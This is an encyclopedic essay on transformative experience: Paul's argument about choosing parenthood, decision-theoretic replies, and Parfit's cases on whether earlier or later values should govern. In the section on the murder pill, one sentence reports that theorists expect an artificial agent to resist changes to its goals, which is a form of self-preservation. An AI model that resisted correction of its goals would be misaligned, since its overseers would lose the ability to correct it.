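# Transformative experience and whether to judge a change of values from before or after it

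## A change of values and the two standpoints on it

In philosophy, a transformative experience is one that teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and that also changes what she cares about most. Becoming a parent, going to war, emigrating and falling seriously ill are common examples. Before the change, she judges it by the values, beliefs and concepts she has at the time, which make up her earlier standpoint. Afterwards, she judges it by those she has since acquired, which make up her later standpoint. The two judgements can conflict, and philosophers disagree about which should prevail, if either should.

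The best-known illustration is a fictional case from *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of the philosopher L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014). A person has one chance to become a vampire, permanently, through a painless bite. The person would gain immortality, great strength and a range of new senses, but would have to drink blood and keep out of the sun. All her friends, who used to live and think much as she does, have already accepted. They drink only the blood of cows and chickens. They are delighted with the change and would not go back if they could. When she presses them for details, they reply that a human cannot understand and that she will have to become a vampire to find out.

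Someone who is still deciding cannot easily tell how much weight to give this gladness. Paul is cautious about it because the friends now have the preferences of vampires, so they judge the life by a standard that the human does not share. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, adds that the bite itself may have twisted their desires. The converts may have discovered a good that humans cannot see, or the bite may have produced both the new life and their approval of it, and they would sound equally enthusiastic in both cases. The human's own reluctance is not a safe guide either, since she has never tried the life and, if she refuses it, will never learn what she missed. Paul concludes only that testimony gives incomplete information, not that it is useless.

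Paul's main real-life case is the decision to have a first child. In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) described a woman who has no children, loves her life as it is and regards being child-free as part of who she is. Every parent she asks tells her that she would come to think parenthood the best way to live, and Paul stipulates that all the research supports this. The woman should not have a child according to her present values, but she should according to the values she would have as a mother.

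Paul acknowledges that the real evidence is less tidy than this. Some parents get roughly the life they expected, and others find that the balance of joy and difficulty does not suit them. A third group is surprised by the life, but becoming a parent changes them so that they welcome it. The conflict can therefore also run in the opposite direction. A woman who longed for a child may become a mother who wishes she had stayed childless.

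### Preference, utility and expected utility

An agent prefers one outcome to another if she ranks it higher. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it. The number need not measure pleasure. A person may give a high utility to a hard life that she thinks is worth living, and Paul warns against reducing utility to pleasure and pain.

People seldom know for certain which outcome an action will bring, so decision theorists evaluate the action by its expected utility. They calculate this by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Marcus Arvan explains in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) that, on the orthodox theory, a rational agent takes the action with the greatest expected utility.

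The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates the calculation with a bet on a football team, in which dollars stand in for utility. The team has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A bettor who stakes $100 gains $105 if it wins and loses the stake if it does not. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.5, against 0 for not betting, so someone who maximises expected value will bet. A more cautious person might follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and keep her $100. To apply either rule, a person needs to know how good or bad each outcome is.

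A change of values changes a person's utility function. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the child-free woman now assigns a utility of 8 to a child-free life and 3 to motherhood, and that as a mother she would assign them 4 and 9. Suppose also that she is certain of this, so probabilities can be ignored. Motherhood is then worse by 5 on her present utility function and better by 5 on her future one. The formula for expected utility works with either function and gives no way to choose between them. She also can't settle the matter by observing that 9 is more than 8, because the two numbers are on different scales and she would first need a way to convert one into the other. Paul goes further in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), arguing that the woman cannot rationally choose by imagining what motherhood would be like for her.

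### Two kinds of transformation

Paul's definition of a transformative experience has two parts, and each can occur without the other.

An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person what it is like to have it, and she could not have learned this without that experience or one like it. Paul's example is a first taste of durian, a pungent fruit from Southeast Asia. Some people compare it to vanilla ice cream eaten beside a sewer and others call it the king of fruits, but a newcomer can learn how it tastes to her only by trying it. Tasting it also gives her the ability to imagine eating it on other occasions, but it doesn't change her ambitions or loyalties.

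In a sense every apple is new, because it differs slightly from the last one. Paul's answer to this worry is that the experience must be of a kind the person has not had before, so small variations within a familiar kind do not count (Randell, 2023, *Familiar transformative experiences*).

An experience is personally transformative if it changes the person's core preferences or point of view. Core preferences are the ones that organise her other choices and that she sees as central to who she is. They can change without any new kind of experience. In an interview for the podcast site Preposterous Universe, Paul remarked that many life-changing experiences do not teach people new things in the way that interests her. Randell imagines Sam, a BASE jumper (someone who parachutes from cliffs and buildings), repeating a frightening jump. This time he stays calm. He realises that he can master fear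 in the rest of his life too, and his outlook changes. He already knew what the jump was like, so on Paul's strict definition his transformation is only personal. Randell disagrees. She thinks Sam does learn something, because he comes to a familiar experience with different expectations, and she would count this as epistemic transformation.

For most people, parenthood brings both new knowledge and new preferences. A new mother learns what it is like to be attached to her particular child. She could not have known this beforehand, because the attachment depends so much on the character of a child she had not yet met. Her priorities then shift to center on the child. In Paul's account, the new knowledge causes the new preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the two may arise together without one causing the other, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats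 their order as an open empirical question.

Both parts of the definition have precedents in earlier work. On the epistemic part, David Lewis examined what a person gains by having an experience herself in *What Experience Teaches* (1988). Frank Jackson had earlier imagined Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, has read everything there is to read about colour, and still learns something when she first sees red. Jackson used the case to argue against physicalism, the doctrine that everything is physical. Paul takes from it only the point that some knowledge requires experience.

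On the personal side, Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She thought that decision theory doesn't cover life's biggest decisions, partly because they change the desires and beliefs the chooser would have to reason from. Paul's 2014 book joined these two lines of thought, and most of the current literature responds to it.

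### Three kinds of change

People say that someone has "changed her mind about what matters" in situations that differ a good deal.

Sometimes a person learns new facts while her values stay the same. Suppose the bettor hears that the team's best player is injured, and she lowers her estimate of its chance of winning to 40 per cent. The expected value of the bet falls to 0.4 × 105 + 0.6 × (−100) = −18, so she keeps her money, which she wants just as much as before. Similarly, a woman who hopes for a child may postpone trying for one when she learns that her employer offers no parental leave. She can learn this by reading a contract. As Ongchoco, Davis and colleagues observe in *When New Experience Leads to New Knowledge* (2024), learning something new does not always take a new experience. Her judgement changes only because she has more information, and she would have judged the same way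 earlier if she had had that information then.

In other cases the values themselves change. Before her child is born, a woman prefers a weekend of uninterrupted work to one with a small child, and a year later she prefers the reverse. The change need not be due to a fact she was missing, since she might have believed an accurate forecast of her future preferences and still not have wanted the life that went with them.

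A discovery can also leave an old value without a clear object. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Suppose she had organised her life around doing God's will. Her world model, the set of things and states she uses to represent the world, no longer includes God. She may still want to do God's will, but nothing in the world as she now understands it would count as doing it or failing to.

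She then has to rebuild her preferences to fit the new picture. She might keep helping strangers because she finds that she values it for its own sake, keep attending services for the company, or give up both. While she believed, she had no reason to separate these things from obedience to God, so her old goal gives her little guidance about which to keep. Her situation is usually called an ontological crisis, and Peter de Blanc treated the problem formally for artificial agents in a 2011 paper.

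A single event can combine these changes. A religious conversion alters beliefs, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saul's whole way of living also changed when he became the Apostle Paul on the road to Damascus. Parenthood brings new facts about sleep and money along with new values. When a mother says that she now knows better, she may mean that she has learned those facts or that she has come to care about something different. Before she became a mother, she could have checked the facts but had no comparable way to check the values.

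### Three questions about a change

A mother tells her child-free friend that becoming a parent was the best thing she ever did. Her remark can seem to answer three questions at once: whether to undergo the change, whether a person loses anything by it, and whose judgment of it should bind other people.

The friend faces the first of these now. She should stay as she is if we judge by her present values, but have the child if we judge by the values she would have as a mother. The later standpoint is odd because it will exist only if she has the child, so if she declines, she will never regret the decision from that standpoint.

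Even if the mother chose well, she may have lost something. She can be glad of her child and still count an abandoned career as a real loss. That loss may be very large by her earlier values, since raising a child can mean giving up or cutting back other pursuits, but seem trivial by her later ones. She may have discovered that those pursuits were worth little, or she may no longer be able to feel what they were worth to her. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists it as an open question whether people who go through such a change lose access to what their earlier experiences were like.

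Other people often have to act on one standpoint or the other, which raises the question of whose verdict should bind them. Suppose the child-free woman asks a surgeon to sterilise her, and he believes she would be glad of a child if she had one. Her present values favour the operation, but the values she would have as a mother count against it. Even if the surgeon could establish that she would be better off as a parent, he would still have to ask whether that entitles him to refuse.

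A similar issue came up in the discussion after Paul's 2014 talk, when David Rand argued from natural selection that people can rationally expect to be glad they had children, since otherwise the species would have died out. Paul replied that this amounts to telling people to replace their current selves with future ones, and that it would be "deeply problematic" to call those who do not want children irrational. If Rand's argument is sound, it supports a prediction about how a parent will feel, but it does not settle what anyone else may do on the basis of that prediction.

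The conflict can also involve other people after the change. Suppose that before giving birth a woman makes her partner promise to hold her to her plan of returning to work, and six months later she asks him to forget the promise. He should keep it according to her earlier values but let it go according to her later ones. Relatives and doctors face a graver version when a patient with dementia seems to want something she ruled out in an advance directive while she was well. She is no longer legally competent to revise the directive, so someone else has to decide which of her wishes to follow.

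## The argument that some changes cannot be evaluated in advance

People usually decide whether to have a child by picturing life with one and life without one, and asking which they would rather live. Guides for prospective parents recommend the method. Paul's argument that a choice made in this way is not rational has four premises:

1. The choice turns on subjective value, which is the value an outcome has for a person because of what it is like for her to live through it.
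2. To judge the subjective value of an outcome, she has to know what living through it is like.
3. She cannot know this beforehand, because becoming a parent is epistemically transformative.
4. Becoming a parent may also change the preferences by which she values outcomes.

If the choice depends on a value that the woman cannot know, she cannot compare parenthood with childlessness. Paul grants that people also have other reasons, such as a wish to pass on their genes or a concern for the environment. She thinks subjective value still matters to these people, because parenthood might be so good or so bad for them that this would outweigh everything else.

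The claim that only experience can supply the missing knowledge comes from Lewis and from Jackson's case of Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. Lewis's example was Vegemite, a salty Australian spread he had never tasted. He held that no lesson could teach him its taste. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns a new fact when she first sees red, grasps an old fact in a new way or, as Lewis thought, gains abilities such as imagining the colour. Paul takes no side, because her argument works on any of these accounts.

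Paul then argues that since Mary does not know what red looks like, she can't tell whether seeing it will delight or frighten her, how strongly she will react, or what she will want afterwards. Jackson's Mary knows all of science, so she might work out her reactions from facts about her brain, but Paul removes this possibility because no real chooser has such knowledge. Paul thinks a childless person is in Mary's position because she has never held her own newborn or gone through the exhaustion and intensity of caring for it, and nothing else in her life is similar enough to extrapolate from.

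The change of preferences raises a separate problem, which is whether to judge by present or future preferences. This problem would remain even if the woman learned exactly what each day of motherhood would be like. Standard decision theory uses present preferences. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa point out in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that it gives no guidance on how much future ones should count. In a case like parenthood, the two problems make each other worse. Daniel Villiger notes in a survey article, *Transformative Experience* (2024), that someone who cannot foresee how her preferences will change may also become unsure of values that have little to do with how life feels.

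### A worked example

Suppose a woman values remaining childless at 60. She thinks having a child has a 0.7 chance of going well, which she values at 90, and a 0.3 chance of going badly, which she values at 20. The expected value of having a child is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69, which is more than 60, so by this calculation, having a child is the better choice.

Paul accepts that ordinary people can only estimate, but she objects that the woman has no basis for the 90 or the 20, because both figures measure what it would be like for her to be a parent. The probabilities are also doubtful if the woman has little evidence about how someone like her would respond. The 60 is better supported, because it describes a life much like the one she already leads, but it can't guide her choice without a figure to compare it with. Paul therefore thinks that deciding against having a child by imagining parenthood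 is no more rational than deciding in favour that way.

The result is sensitive to the doubtful figures. If the good outcome is worth 75, the expected value of having a child drops to 58.5, which is lower than the value of remaining childless. With the original values, remaining childless is the better option if the chance of a good outcome is below four in seven, or about 57 per cent.

An obvious remedy is to treat the unknown value as another uncertainty. The woman might replace the 90 with an equal chance of 60, 90 or 120. These average 90, so the expected value is 69 again. Under the formula, she should therefore make the same choice as someone who knew that the good outcome was worth exactly 90. The philosopher John Collins thinks this is a mistake and that decision theory should allow for rational neophobia, a reasonable reluctance to try something because one cannot know its value.

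Collins suggests a decision theory like Isaac Levi's, in which a utility can be indeterminate. The woman might say only that having a child is worth somewhere between 20 and 90, without assigning probabilities within the range. Having a child is better than remaining childless on some of these values and worse on others, so both options remain admissible. She may then compare the worst outcome of each option, which is 20 for having a child and 60 for remaining childless, and so remain childless. This shows how declining could be rational, which defends the cautious chooser but is less helpful to Paul.

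Paul and Collins also disagree about what the woman is ignorant of. As Villiger reports, Collins argued that Paul must be treating utilities as facts over and above a person's preferences, facts that hold for the woman but that she cannot know. Paul replied that a person who cannot represent an outcome to herself does not yet have any real preference about it. If Paul is right, the woman has no unknown utility to assign probabilities to. Yoaav Isaacs holds that standard decision theory uses only the agent's current preferences and does not require her to find out her utilities. On his view, a transformative choice is just a choice with a lot of uncertainty.

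The disagreement comes down to whether someone can have a preference about an experience she cannot imagine. It seems she can, at least sometimes. Most people have never been tortured and do not know what it is like, yet they strongly prefer to avoid it.

The argument may also apply too widely. Dougherty and colleagues imagine that Mary has escaped from her room and someone asks her on a date. If she thinks the date has even a slight chance of leading to parenthood, she needs a value for parenthood before she can calculate whether to accept. Nearly every decision carries some chance of a new kind of experience, so the argument would rule out using decision theory for almost all of them. Paul's later work concentrates on high-stakes choices in which people's reports conflict and core preferences may change. Dougherty and colleagues reply that the difficulty then comes entirely from the conflicting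 reports and changing preferences, not from the novelty of the experience.

### Earlier experience and imagination

Some critics deny that parenthood is as unfamiliar as red was to Mary. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, offers her own life as a counterexample. She sometimes had parental feelings for her sister, who is seven years younger. She also watched a close friend raise a first baby, and came to love that baby in a way that was new to her. When she had her own child, she felt a joy she had not felt before, as she had expected she would, and loving her child was much as she had imagined.

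Harman also distinguishes a prospective parent's not knowing which experience she will have from her not knowing what it would be like. A woman may not know whether her pregnancy will be easy or whether the baby will sleep, but decision theory was built to handle this ordinary uncertainty. Paul needs the stronger claim that the woman cannot know what any of these possibilities would be like, and Harman thinks this is false. A woman who has already suffered from depression, for example, knows a good deal about what postpartum depression would be like.

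Meena Krishnamurthy argues that people can learn what having a child is like from experiences of similar types, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives babysitting and raising a cat as examples. Sharadin argues in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* (2015) that what an experience is like depends on ordinary facts about it and facts about the person, and that she can learn these beforehand. For instance, she may already know how she copes with losing sleep and being short of money. Zimmerman and Ullman built a model of how people judge unfamiliar things by the most similar things they know. Someone who has never eaten a yellow grape can reason from red and green ones, and someone who has never eaten a grape can reason from other fruit.

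Paul answers Harman that if she really did know what motherhood would be like, then motherhood was not transformative for her, and the transformation had already happened, perhaps while she was caring for her sister. This answer is consistent, but it narrows Paul's argument considerably. The argument no longer applies to parenthood in general, only to people whose earlier lives have not prepared them for it. The chooser must also judge whether her own preparation is good enough. Harman could confirm her forecast only after her child was born, and another woman might feel just as sure and then be surprised. The reply from similar experience is weakest for someone deaf from birth who is thinking of acquiring hearing, because she may have no relevant experience at all.

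Amy Kind argues that imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining a first evening of babysitting, and that a person with a good enough imagination can work up from babysitting to parenthood. Nomy Arpaly puts more weight on how bad most people are at imagining. For example, hardly anyone who imagines a giraffe drinking coffee realizes unprompted that the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the giraffe's stomach. She also describes a family that refuses to believe a depressed relative's account of the illness because they are sure they can imagine it. In both cases people go wrong by missing details or trusting themselves too much, and in principle they could do better.

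These arguments may show that experience is not the only source of this kind of knowledge, but they give limited help to someone who has to choose now. Paul says that in practice people can learn what something is like only by experiencing it. She could therefore accept that someone with a perfect imagination could know what parenthood is like without experiencing it, while doubting that a real prospective parent can.

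Villiger reports that Mathony and Messerli, in a 2022 meta-analysis of studies on affective forecasting (predicting how one will feel), found that people were no worse at predicting their feelings about transformative outcomes than about familiar ones. This counts against the idea that transformative choices are uniquely hard to forecast. The forecasts may still be too inaccurate to rely on, since people may forecast both kinds of outcome poorly. A person might also predict correctly that she will be happy and still not know what that happiness will be like.

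### Testimony and the mystery closet

The most direct reply to Paul is that a person can learn how good an experience is without learning what it is like. Dougherty and colleagues imagine a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives each visitor an experience that almost no one has had before. Entry is free, and thousands of people have been in and all greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it, so it would be rational for her to go in. Harman uses a similar example with two boxes, one that has left everyone who opened it happier and one that has left everyone who opened it worse off.

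The example depends on separating what an experience is like from its value. Two people may taste the same sugar and differ in how much they like it. People can also judge an experience's value without knowing what it is like, as when someone who has never spent a year in solitary confinement judges that it would be bad. The evidence doesn't have to be verbal. An observer watching a dog race about on a beach, chase a seagull and wag its tail can tell that the dog is enjoying itself, though she has no idea what it is like to be a dog.

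Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul has accepted, in conversation, that it can be rational to rely on testimony in a case like the Mystery Closet. She maintains that many transformative choices are different because people vary so much in how they value the outcome. In the worked example, the woman might conclude from mixed reports only that her chance of a good outcome is between 0.5 and 0.8. The expected value of having a child would then be between 55 and 76, which could be lower or higher than the 60 for remaining childless.

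This is a real obstacle, but Dougherty and colleagues argue that it comes from the state of the evidence. They borrow a case from Adam Elga in which a stranger takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody can say with much precision how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, even though toothpaste is familiar. Some philosophers respond by allowing a rational person to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Whatever the right response is, it applies to both the bag and parenthood.

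Harman considers how testimony could help Cecile, a woman who finds it hard to imagine being a parent at all. Her friends can tell her what has been good and bad about their lives with and without children. A trusted adviser might tell her that most people of her temperament and circumstances have richer lives as parents. Harman admits that people say too little about some things, such as the difficulties of breastfeeding. She thinks this leaves Cecile less well informed, but that a decision is still rational if it makes sense given the evidence the person has. She also warns that parents being glad they had a child does not by itself show that their lives went better.

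Sarah Moss questions whether people can apply general statistics to themselves. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, half of all women who have given birth describe it as miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who declined an epidural, an anaesthetic injection, do so. A woman who might decline one cannot know that her own chance is 50 per cent, because she may belong to the group with the lower figure. A prospective parent has a worse version of this problem, because she may not know which of her traits matter and so can't tell whether she belongs to a group for which the general figure is wrong.

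In the worked example, the 0.7 might be correct for parents in general, while the figure for women who share some unnoticed trait with the woman deciding is 0.5. The expected value of having a child would then be 55, and remaining childless would be the better choice. Moss's point shows that the woman may not know her chances, but this stops her from calculating only if she has to know the probabilities she acts on. On the usual view, reasonable estimates are enough, and she can revise hers when she learns that the trait matters.

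Sometimes a person does not need to assign a precise value to an unknown outcome because the alternative is so bad. Rachel McKinnon gives the example of a trans person deciding whether to transition. Many trans people suffer severe depression before they transition and are at risk of suicide. Someone in that position can rationally decide to transition without knowing exactly what life afterwards will be like.

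### From rationality to authenticity

Paul replies that a person who chooses in these ways is no longer choosing by what the experience will be like for her. According to Villiger, Paul now accepts that testimony about the value of an outcome can sometimes make a choice rational. But she thinks the choice would usually not be authentic. For Paul, a choice is authentic when the person assigns the value herself by mentally simulating the outcome. Even if the person miraculously knew the right value without simulating anything, choosing by it would not be authentic. Paul advises choosing for the sake of discovering what the new life is like.

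Paul first concluded that the woman could not choose rationally in the ordinary way, but she now says that the woman may have to give up either rationality or an ideal of how people should make personal choices. The argument therefore depends on that ideal, and someone facing the choice might reasonably ask why she should accept it.

Paul tries to show the appeal of requiring first-personal deliberation with the case of Anne, who has always believed that a child would make her miserable but decides to have one because she knows it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre, but Dougherty and colleagues think Anne has simply changed her mind after looking at the evidence about other parents. They suspect that Paul has confused two meanings of "first-personal". Deliberation can be first-personal because a person imagines an experience from the inside, or because she aims to satisfy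 her own preferences. Authenticity plausibly requires her to pursue her own preferences, but Anne can do that using survey data.

Their reply is convincing about the source of the evidence, but Anne can still seem odd for another reason. If she expects to be happy only because having a child would change what she wants, the survey is evidence about preferences she does not have yet, which again raises the problem of changing preferences.

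Other critics reject the ideal more directly. John Campbell objects that Paul ties authenticity too closely to knowing what things are like and leaves out what matters to a person in the world beyond her own experience. Antti Kauppinen thinks people should base such choices on something objectively valuable that fits their commitments and builds on what they have already done. Someone who has spent years working with children and wants to raise one could choose parenthood on that basis, and it would be strange to call her choice inauthentic because she had not imagined what being a parent would feel like.

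### How people make such choices

Paul defends her emphasis on subjective value partly by appealing to culture. She holds that people in affluent Western societies ordinarily make these decisions by thinking about what their lives will be like, and that someone who decides without considering this rejects a central part of how the culture thinks. She accepts that a person who has a child because she needs an heir does not face the problem. How far the argument applies therefore depends on how people make these decisions, which researchers can investigate.

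Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, first work out when an unknown value could change a decision. They imagine a woman who gives 40 per cent of the weight to her partner's wishes, 35 per cent to money and 25 per cent to what parenthood would be like. Her partner very much wants a child, and money favours neither option, so each option gets half of its weight. Having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.175. If the unknown experience counted entirely against having a child, the second score would rise only to 0.425. She can therefore choose rationally without knowing what parenthood is like. An unknown value can overturn the result whatever the other values are only if it carries at least half of the total weight.

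Reuter and Messerli then asked people recruited online to imagine deciding whether to have a child and to rate six considerations from 0 to 10. The table shows average ratings for the four considerations rated highest by the 53 participants who were not parents.

| Consideration | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Discussing it with a partner | 8.66 |
| External factors such as financial costs | 8.26 |
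| Fit with goals in life | 7.85 |
| Imagining what being a parent will feel like | 7.68 |

The differences between these four were not statistically significant. When the researchers converted each person's ratings into shares of the decision, imagining what parenthood would feel like received 17 per cent on average. They had not asked whether each consideration favoured having a child, so they tested all 32 combinations in which the other five counted wholly for or wholly against it. On average, the unknown value of the experience made no difference to the decision in about 65 per cent of these combinations. In a separate scenario, participants had to choose between leaving Earth and living under alien rule. They rated what the experience would be like above every other consideration, but its unknown value still made no difference in 59 per cent of combinations.

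The survey shows that people care about several things when they think about having a child. It is weaker evidence that subjective value carries little weight. With six considerations, a participant who rated them all equally would assign each about 17 per cent, so the method made it very hard for any one of them to reach half. The model also limits how good or bad the unknown experience can be, whereas Paul worries that it might outweigh everything else. The categories may also overlap, since a woman may talk to her partner partly to find out what parenthood would be like for her.

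Another study gives Paul some support on authenticity. In 2022 Oktar and Lombrozo gave people stories in which careful deliberation and intuition pointed to different choices. In one story, a method described as accurate favoured one potential romantic partner, but another felt right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that participants strongly preferred the partner who felt right, and that they favoured intuition more when they thought authenticity was at stake. People seem reluctant to leave such choices to even a reliable procedure. But a gut feeling about a partner is not a detailed simulation of life with that person, so the result does not show that people share Paul's particular ideal.

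Paul allows exceptions to this argument. Villiger explains that, for Paul, a person can authentically refuse heroin without having tried it if science shows very clearly that taking it would be bad for her in the long run. This suggests that good enough evidence can take the place of imagination. If so, then in Paul's case of the child-free woman, where all the research favours parenthood, the woman's inability to imagine being a mother is no longer the obstacle, but her present values still conflict with the ones she would have as a mother.

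## The view that the values held before the change should govern

The simplest argument for judging a change of values from the earlier standpoint is that a person has only her present values to decide with. The child-free woman has to decide now, and the mother she might become does not exist yet, so she can't take part in the choice. If the woman trusts that mother's judgement, it is because she now thinks it worth trusting.

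Standard decision theory also relies on present preferences. As Pettigrew (2018) describes it in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the agent rates each outcome as a whole by her current utility function, and a change in her values is one feature of the outcome. In the earlier example, the woman gave 8 to a child-free life and 3 to motherhood. Suppose the 3 consists of 1 for the life itself and 2 for her being glad of it. Her later gladness then counts, but only as much as she now cares about it.

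The example also shows a weakness in the argument. If she cared far more about being glad, she might count her gladness as 8 instead of 2. Motherhood would then total 9 and beat the child-free life, even though she would still be using her present utility function. So the formula is compatible with deferring to one's future self. Pettigrew considers the reply that this is no problem, because a person's present utilities already include whatever weight she wants to give to her other values. He answers that she still has to work out what that weight should be.

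Someone who acts on present values can still welcome a change in tastes. Pettigrew's brother, who hated broccoli, asked why he would want to learn to like it, since he would then eat it and he hated it. The question is funny because he values enjoying his food whenever he eats it, and by that standard coming to like broccoli would be a gain. A change in values is harder to welcome in this way. Pettigrew imagines Aneri, who values self-direction and could join the police. The job would frustrate her as she is now because it leaves little room for self-direction, but doing it would make her value conformity more, and the job would then suit her. If she were happy to take any job that would change her to fit it, it would be hard to see in what sense she valued self-direction at all.

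### The murder pill

A thought experiment about a pill illustrates this view. In the version told by erratio, a LessWrong contributor, Gandhi is a perfect pacifist, and the pill would make murder seem acceptable to him without changing his other values. He refuses it because he does not want his future self to do things that his present self cannot accept. Suppose the seller adds that everyone who takes the pill is delighted with the result. This should not reassure Gandhi, because he objects to people being dead, and his being happy afterward would not prevent their deaths.

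Gandhi's refusal of a pill that would make him want to kill supports this view less than it seems to. Killing harms other people, so we can explain why he should refuse without deciding whether his earlier or later values should govern. We can also reverse the example by offering a contented murderer a pill that would make him peaceful. He could appeal to his current values to refuse it, just as Gandhi does, but few people would think he had chosen well.

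The view does not always require people to keep their present values. erratio asks whether it would be right to force the pill on Gandhi if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. If Gandhi wants as few people as possible to die, he might take the pill willingly, as long as he did not expect to go on killing. If he cares most that he himself never kills, he will still refuse. His present values decide either way, and he protects them only as far as doing so serves what he cares about. Theorists reason similarly when they expect an artificial agent to resist changes to its goals.

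### Ideals and predicted changes of mind

Derek Parfit (1984) gives an argument in *Reasons and Persons* that doesn't depend on harm to others. He uses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Some theorists hold that a rational person gives equal weight to all his present and future desires. On this view, the young man must keep the way to respectability open, and should not sign a petition that might seriously embarrass him in middle age unless he has stronger reasons to sign. Parfit thinks it would be irrational for the young man to give as much weight to what he believes is worthless as to what he believes is justified.

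Parfit compares values with beliefs. Nobody can honestly say that something is true but that he does not believe it, though he can say that it is true and that he may one day stop believing it. Similarly, the young man can foresee that he will come to value status and think that this will be a mistake.

The argument applies only to desires that rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting. If the child-free woman thinks motherhood is a fine life that she happens not to want, she does not believe her future values would be mistaken, so she cannot discount them on this ground.

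### Binding oneself in advance

Nagel's young man has to decide only how to act now. Parfit also imagines someone who tries to control what will happen after his values have changed. A young nineteenth-century Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit vast estates in several years, and he intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse consent, even if he asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think he has ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

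The young man binds himself in advance, and so treats his older self as he would any other landowner who might keep the land from the peasants. This makes sense given the values he holds when he signs. Pettigrew gives a less dramatic example. Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities once he retires. Fernando likes the idea, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children, and he cannot reverse the decision. If his present values govern, he should sign up.

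It is harder to say whether the Russian's wife should keep her promise. Parfit compares her with someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes, even if he begs for them. The person who made that promise can ignore the begging because addiction clouds the friend's judgement, as temptation clouded Odysseus's when he heard the Sirens. The Russian, however, is of sound mind, and most people think that someone of sound mind can release another person from any promise made to him. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If he then tells them to ignore his last order and retreat, they should retreat.

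Parfit suggests that the wife can still think herself bound by her promise if she believes that she made it to the young man she married, and that a later self has in a sense replaced him. In the first version of the story, in *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973), the young man speaks only of a "later self", but in the 1984 version he speaks of a "corrupted later self". Calling the later self corrupted assumes that the young man's values are the right ones, and the landowner might say instead that he has grown up.

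Standard decision theory requires each agent to use the values he has when he chooses, so the young man should sign the document and the middle-aged man should try to get it revoked. The theory gives the wife no reason to refuse the middle-aged man. Anyone who sides with the young man after the change needs a further reason to think that his values still count.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the idea of successive selves cannot supply this reason. Parfit accepts that people can bind only themselves by their promises. If the landowner counts as someone else, Beck says, the young man had no right to sign away that man's inheritance. The wife has also changed, over what Beck takes to be about twenty years, so her promise may have lapsed. And the husband still has many of his old memories and character traits, so he should have some power to release her.

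Parfit could reply that the young man makes no promise on behalf of his later self, since he only signs a document and receives a promise from his wife. But the estate is not his yet, and if his later self is someone else, it is unclear why he may give away what that person will inherit. Dividing a life into selves may stop the older man from overruling the younger one, but it also weakens the younger man's claim to decide for the older. Advance directives in dementia raise the same difficulty. The doctor is in the wife's position, and there is a further question about how far the patient is still the same person.

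### Central projects

The philosopher Bernard Williams offers a different reason to take the earlier standpoint seriously, which is that some of a person's present values are her reasons for wanting a future at all. He distinguished conditional desires from categorical ones, which notes from Pomona College illustrate. A conditional desire is for something a person wants provided she is alive, such as a good night's sleep or freedom from pain. A categorical desire is for something she wants to be alive for, such as accomplishing something or enjoying her family and friends. Wanting to sleep well if she is alive tomorrow gives her no reason to be alive tomorrow, but wanting to finish a book may.

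Some categorical desires form what Williams called a ground project. According to *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a ground project is closely related to the agent's existence, gives her life meaning and motivates her to go on living. It need not be selfish and may even require self-sacrifice. The young Russian's plan for his land could be a ground project.

Suppose a change would remove all of a person's ground projects and leave her content. If she wants contentment only on the condition that she is alive, that wish gives her no reason to go on living and become that contented person. Her later self would have reasons to live, but her present self does not have those reasons. Parfit quotes Marcel Proust's description of the dread of losing the friends one loves, and the worse dread of not grieving for them. Proust calls this a death, followed by a resurrection in a different self.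 Telling someone who fears such a change that she will get over it confirms her fear, because getting over the loss is part of what she fears.

Few real changes go this far. A woman who has a child usually keeps her friends and some of her other pursuits, and she may already want to find out what kind of parent she would be. People can also lose a central project and still have something to live for. Parfit writes that between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to want something else. He lost the desire without ever deciding that poetry was less worthwhile.

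### Wishes that a person has given up

If earlier values keep their authority after a change, Parfit's lost ambition should give him a strong reason to write poems now, which he thinks most people would find hard to believe. He also imagines spending fifty years working to save Venice and making regular payments to a fund for it. During those years he wants Venice to be saved, and wants to be one of its saviours, even if he later stops caring about it. Then a new passion takes over and he does stop caring. If past desires counted equally with present and future ones, and strong desires counted for more the longer they lasted, those fifty years might outweigh the few he has left. He would then have to keep paying, although he doesn't want to and never will again.

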